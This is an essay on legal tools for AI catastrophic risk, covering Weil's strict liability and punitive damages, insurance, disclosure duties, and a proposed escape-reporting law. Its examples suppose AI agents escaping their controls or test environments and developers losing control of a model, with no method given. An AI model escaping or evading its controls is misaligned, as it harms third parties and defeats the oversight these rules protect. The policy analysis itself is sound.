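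Another weakness of negligence law is that victims must show the company failed to take a precaution a reasonable developer would have taken. If nobody knows how to make a very capable system safe, a company can follow every known precaution, release the system anyway and not be negligent. Weil proposes strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm even if it was careful. Courts already apply this to activities such as "housing wild animals or blasting dynamite".

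Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness, but a company may still have too few assets to pay for a catastrophe. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil therefore proposes punitive damages in smaller cases. A company that causes a minor accident would pay for the accident and also for the catastrophe it risked. Courts could then impose these damages before a catastrophe, while victims can still sue and the company can still pay.

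### How Weil's punitive damages would work

Suppose that a release carries some chance of a catastrophe too large to compensate. Multiplying that chance by the loss gives the expected uninsurable harm. The aim is for the punitive damages that the company can expect to pay to equal this amount. One simple way to write it is:

punitive damages = expected uninsurable harm × share assigned to this kind of accident ÷ probability of this kind of accident

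The shares add up to 1. An accident gets a larger share if the precautions that prevent it would also prevent the catastrophe. Weil calls this relationship elasticity and weights it heavily in his formula.

For example, suppose a developer releases a coding agent with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe that would cost $100 trillion, so the expected uninsurable harm is $100 million. There is also a 10% chance that the agent will escape its controls and do $5 million of damage to another company, and a 50% chance that it will libel somebody. Better control would prevent escapes but not libel, so all the liability for the uninsurable harm is assigned to the escape.

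If the agent escapes, the company pays $5 million in compensation plus $1 billion in punitive damages ($100 million ÷ 10%). The company pays only ordinary damages if the agent libels somebody.

Suppose a $30 million safeguard would halve the chance of an escape and the chance of a catastrophe. Under ordinary liability, the safeguard saves the company 5% of $5 million, or $250,000, so the company doesn't buy it. Under Weil's rule, it also saves 5% of $1 billion in punitive damages, or $50 million, so the company buys it. That $50 million equals the reduction in expected uninsurable harm.

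The rule can fail if a company learns to prevent the small accidents without preventing the large one. A cheap patch might stop half of all minor escapes but have no effect on a much more capable system trying to escape. If courts kept awarding $1 billion per escape, the patch would save the company $50 million without reducing the risk of catastrophe, and might even increase that risk by removing early warnings. In a discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil accepts that this is a potential problem and says it is why elasticity matters so much. A court that noticed the change could cancel the saving by raising the award to $2 billion, but it would have to know that the risk of catastrophe had stayed the same.

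### Can courts do this?

The calculation requires a probability for an event that has never happened. The two sides' experts could easily disagree by a factor of a thousand. In the example, a one-in-a-billion chance would make the punitive damages $1 million, and a one-in-a-thousand chance would make them $1 trillion. Juries would have to choose between these figures, and after an accident they may overestimate how likely a worse accident was.

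This objection is serious, but it applies to every method of controlling the risk. A regulator deciding whether to allow a training run also has to judge the probability of disaster, and so does a board. Courts at least hear both sides under oath and can force a company to hand over its internal estimates. If an executive has publicly put the risk of catastrophe at 10–25%, the company would struggle to persuade a jury that its own product's share of that risk is one in a billion.

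Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness, but victims still have to prove causation. If a business adapts a developer's model and a customer uses it to attack a hospital, the developer, the business and the customer all contribute to the harm. The hospital has to identify the model and link the damage to it. Causation is easier to prove when a developer loses control of a model inside its own laboratory, because nobody else is involved.

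The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. The $1 billion award is 200 times the $5 million in compensation. An award of nine times the compensation would be $45 million, which would reduce the company's expected payment from $100 million to $4.5 million. Most states allow punitive damages only for malicious or reckless behaviour, so Weil's remedy would probably need new legislation, which a court could still strike down.

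Even then, liability could cover only fairly small risks. A company worth $1 trillion can't pay more than $1 trillion for an AI escape. If an escape has a 10% chance, the company's expected payment is at most $100 billion, which equals the expected harm from a 0.1% chance of a $100 trillion catastrophe. A 10% chance of that catastrophe would be a hundred times too large for damages to cover in full. At that level, no amount of damages gives the company the right incentive, and the government has to decide whether to permit the activity at all.

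Scholars also disagree about how much to rely on courts. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argue that tort law, the law of compensation for harm, should mostly fill gaps until governments introduce proper regulation. Weil (2024) replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability directly addresses the main problem, which is that developers impose risks on other people without paying for them. Regulators also have to know which precautions to require, whereas liability leaves that choice to the developer, who usually knows more.

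Weil's argument is strongest for risks that show up first in small accidents, but van der Merwe and colleagues have the better case for a catastrophe that might come without any smaller accident first. Since nobody knows which kind of risk AGI poses, giving up regulation in exchange for liability would be unwise.

### What compulsory insurance would add

A government could require developers to insure against the harm they might cause, as it does with drivers. Victims would then get paid even if the developer went bankrupt. The insurer would also have a reason to inspect the developer, charge more for dangerous practices and refuse to cover the worst ones. According to an announcement by Harvard College (2026), Weil now proposes combining strict liability and punitive damages with insurance requirements that increase with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities.

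An insurer prices a policy by estimating how often it will have to pay and how much. It can do this for cars because millions of drivers have accidents every year. It has no such record for AGI. Suppose a developer wants $10 billion of cover. The expected cost is $10 million a year if the annual chance of a full payout is 0.1%, but $1 billion if the chance is 10%. An insurer that can't tell which is right will either charge something close to the higher figure or refuse to provide cover.

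Insurance claims for losses caused by AI may also arrive all at once. When a storm damages houses in one region, insurers can pay for the repairs with premiums from elsewhere, but a flaw in a widely used model could cause losses at thousands of businesses on the same day. An insurer with many AI customers might not have enough money to pay them all.

Insurers have begun to exclude AI risks from their policies. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from business policies, although AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions yet. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for much of the American insurance industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The *Financial Times* had also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using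 investors' money to settle claims because they couldn't get enough cover.

An insurance exclusion can encourage caution, because a large company without insurance has to pay for its own accidents. But if a small company has no cover and few assets, the people it harms may get nothing. Exclusions also remove the insurer's reason to check a company's precautions.

To price AGI risk, insurers would need several things that developers and governments could provide:

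- Detailed records of incidents and near misses from every developer. California plans to publish anonymised summaries of reports each year from 2027, but these will miss events like the Hugging Face attack.
- Common tests of control, so that an insurer can compare developers and offer a discount to the safer one.
- The right to inspect a developer's research systems and cancel its cover if it ignores a serious weakness.
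- A maximum payout, with a government or an industry fund responsible for losses above it.

American nuclear operators share the cost of large accidents. Each has to buy about $500 million of insurance for a plant. If an accident costs more, every operator has to contribute up to about $160 million per reactor. This makes roughly $16 billion available in total, and the law limits operators' liability to that amount. Each operator therefore has a financial reason to care about safety at its competitors' plants. If five AI developers each had to contribute $20 billion after a disaster at any one of them, they would have a similar reason to insist on inspections.

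A $100 billion fund would cover only a thousandth of a $100 trillion catastrophe, and insurers have limited assets too. Compulsory insurance deals well with a disaster that costs tens of billions of dollars. For larger disasters, its main value is that it stops developers from going ahead if they can't find an insurer, but this gives private insurers a great deal of power over a decision that belongs to the public.

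### Choosing between disclosure, liability and insurance

The best legal tool depends on whether a victim will be able to sue, whether the company could pay, and whether anybody can estimate the risk.

| Harm | Who could sue | Could the company pay? | Most useful legal tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot encourages a teenager to self-harm | The family or the state | Usually | Liability, with fixed damages for breaking specific rules |
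| An agent escapes and hacks another company | The other company or the state | Yes | Incident reports, and punitive damages for the risk taken |
| AI disables a power grid and causes $20 billion of damage | Thousands of people and businesses | Perhaps | Compulsory insurance |
| A developer loses control and millions die | Perhaps nobody | No | Proof of control before training or release |
| A few executives control all automated research | Nobody has a clear claim | Does not apply | A duty to publish who gives orders, and limits on their power |
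| A model with moral status suffers | Nobody | Does not apply | A duty to publish and follow a policy |

Disclosure duties are the easiest place to start because a government can impose them without knowing how large the risk is. They also supply the incident records that courts and insurers need. Legislatures could extend these duties to the neglected parts of AGI ethics with little extra work by amending existing laws. SB 53, for example, already lists ten subjects that a framework has to cover, and a legislature could add the draft commitment's four questions on power, moral status, gains and consent. Companies would then have to assign someone to answer these questions, although a bad answer would still be legal.

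Disclosure can't replace a minimum standard where a company gains a lot by being careless. In the model of the AI supply chain described earlier, Tsoy finds that minimum safety rules increase investment in safety. Strict rules also reduce profits and could drive the provider out of the market. That would be a loss to customers of an ordinary chatbot, but the public should want a system off the market if its developer can't control it.

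A state legislature with time for only one bill should probably amend its existing law. The amendment could require developers to report every escape from a test environment within 72 hours, protect any employee who reports one, and raise the maximum fine to 3% of revenue. A company with $50 billion in revenue that hid an escape could then be fined up to $1.5 billion instead of $1 million.
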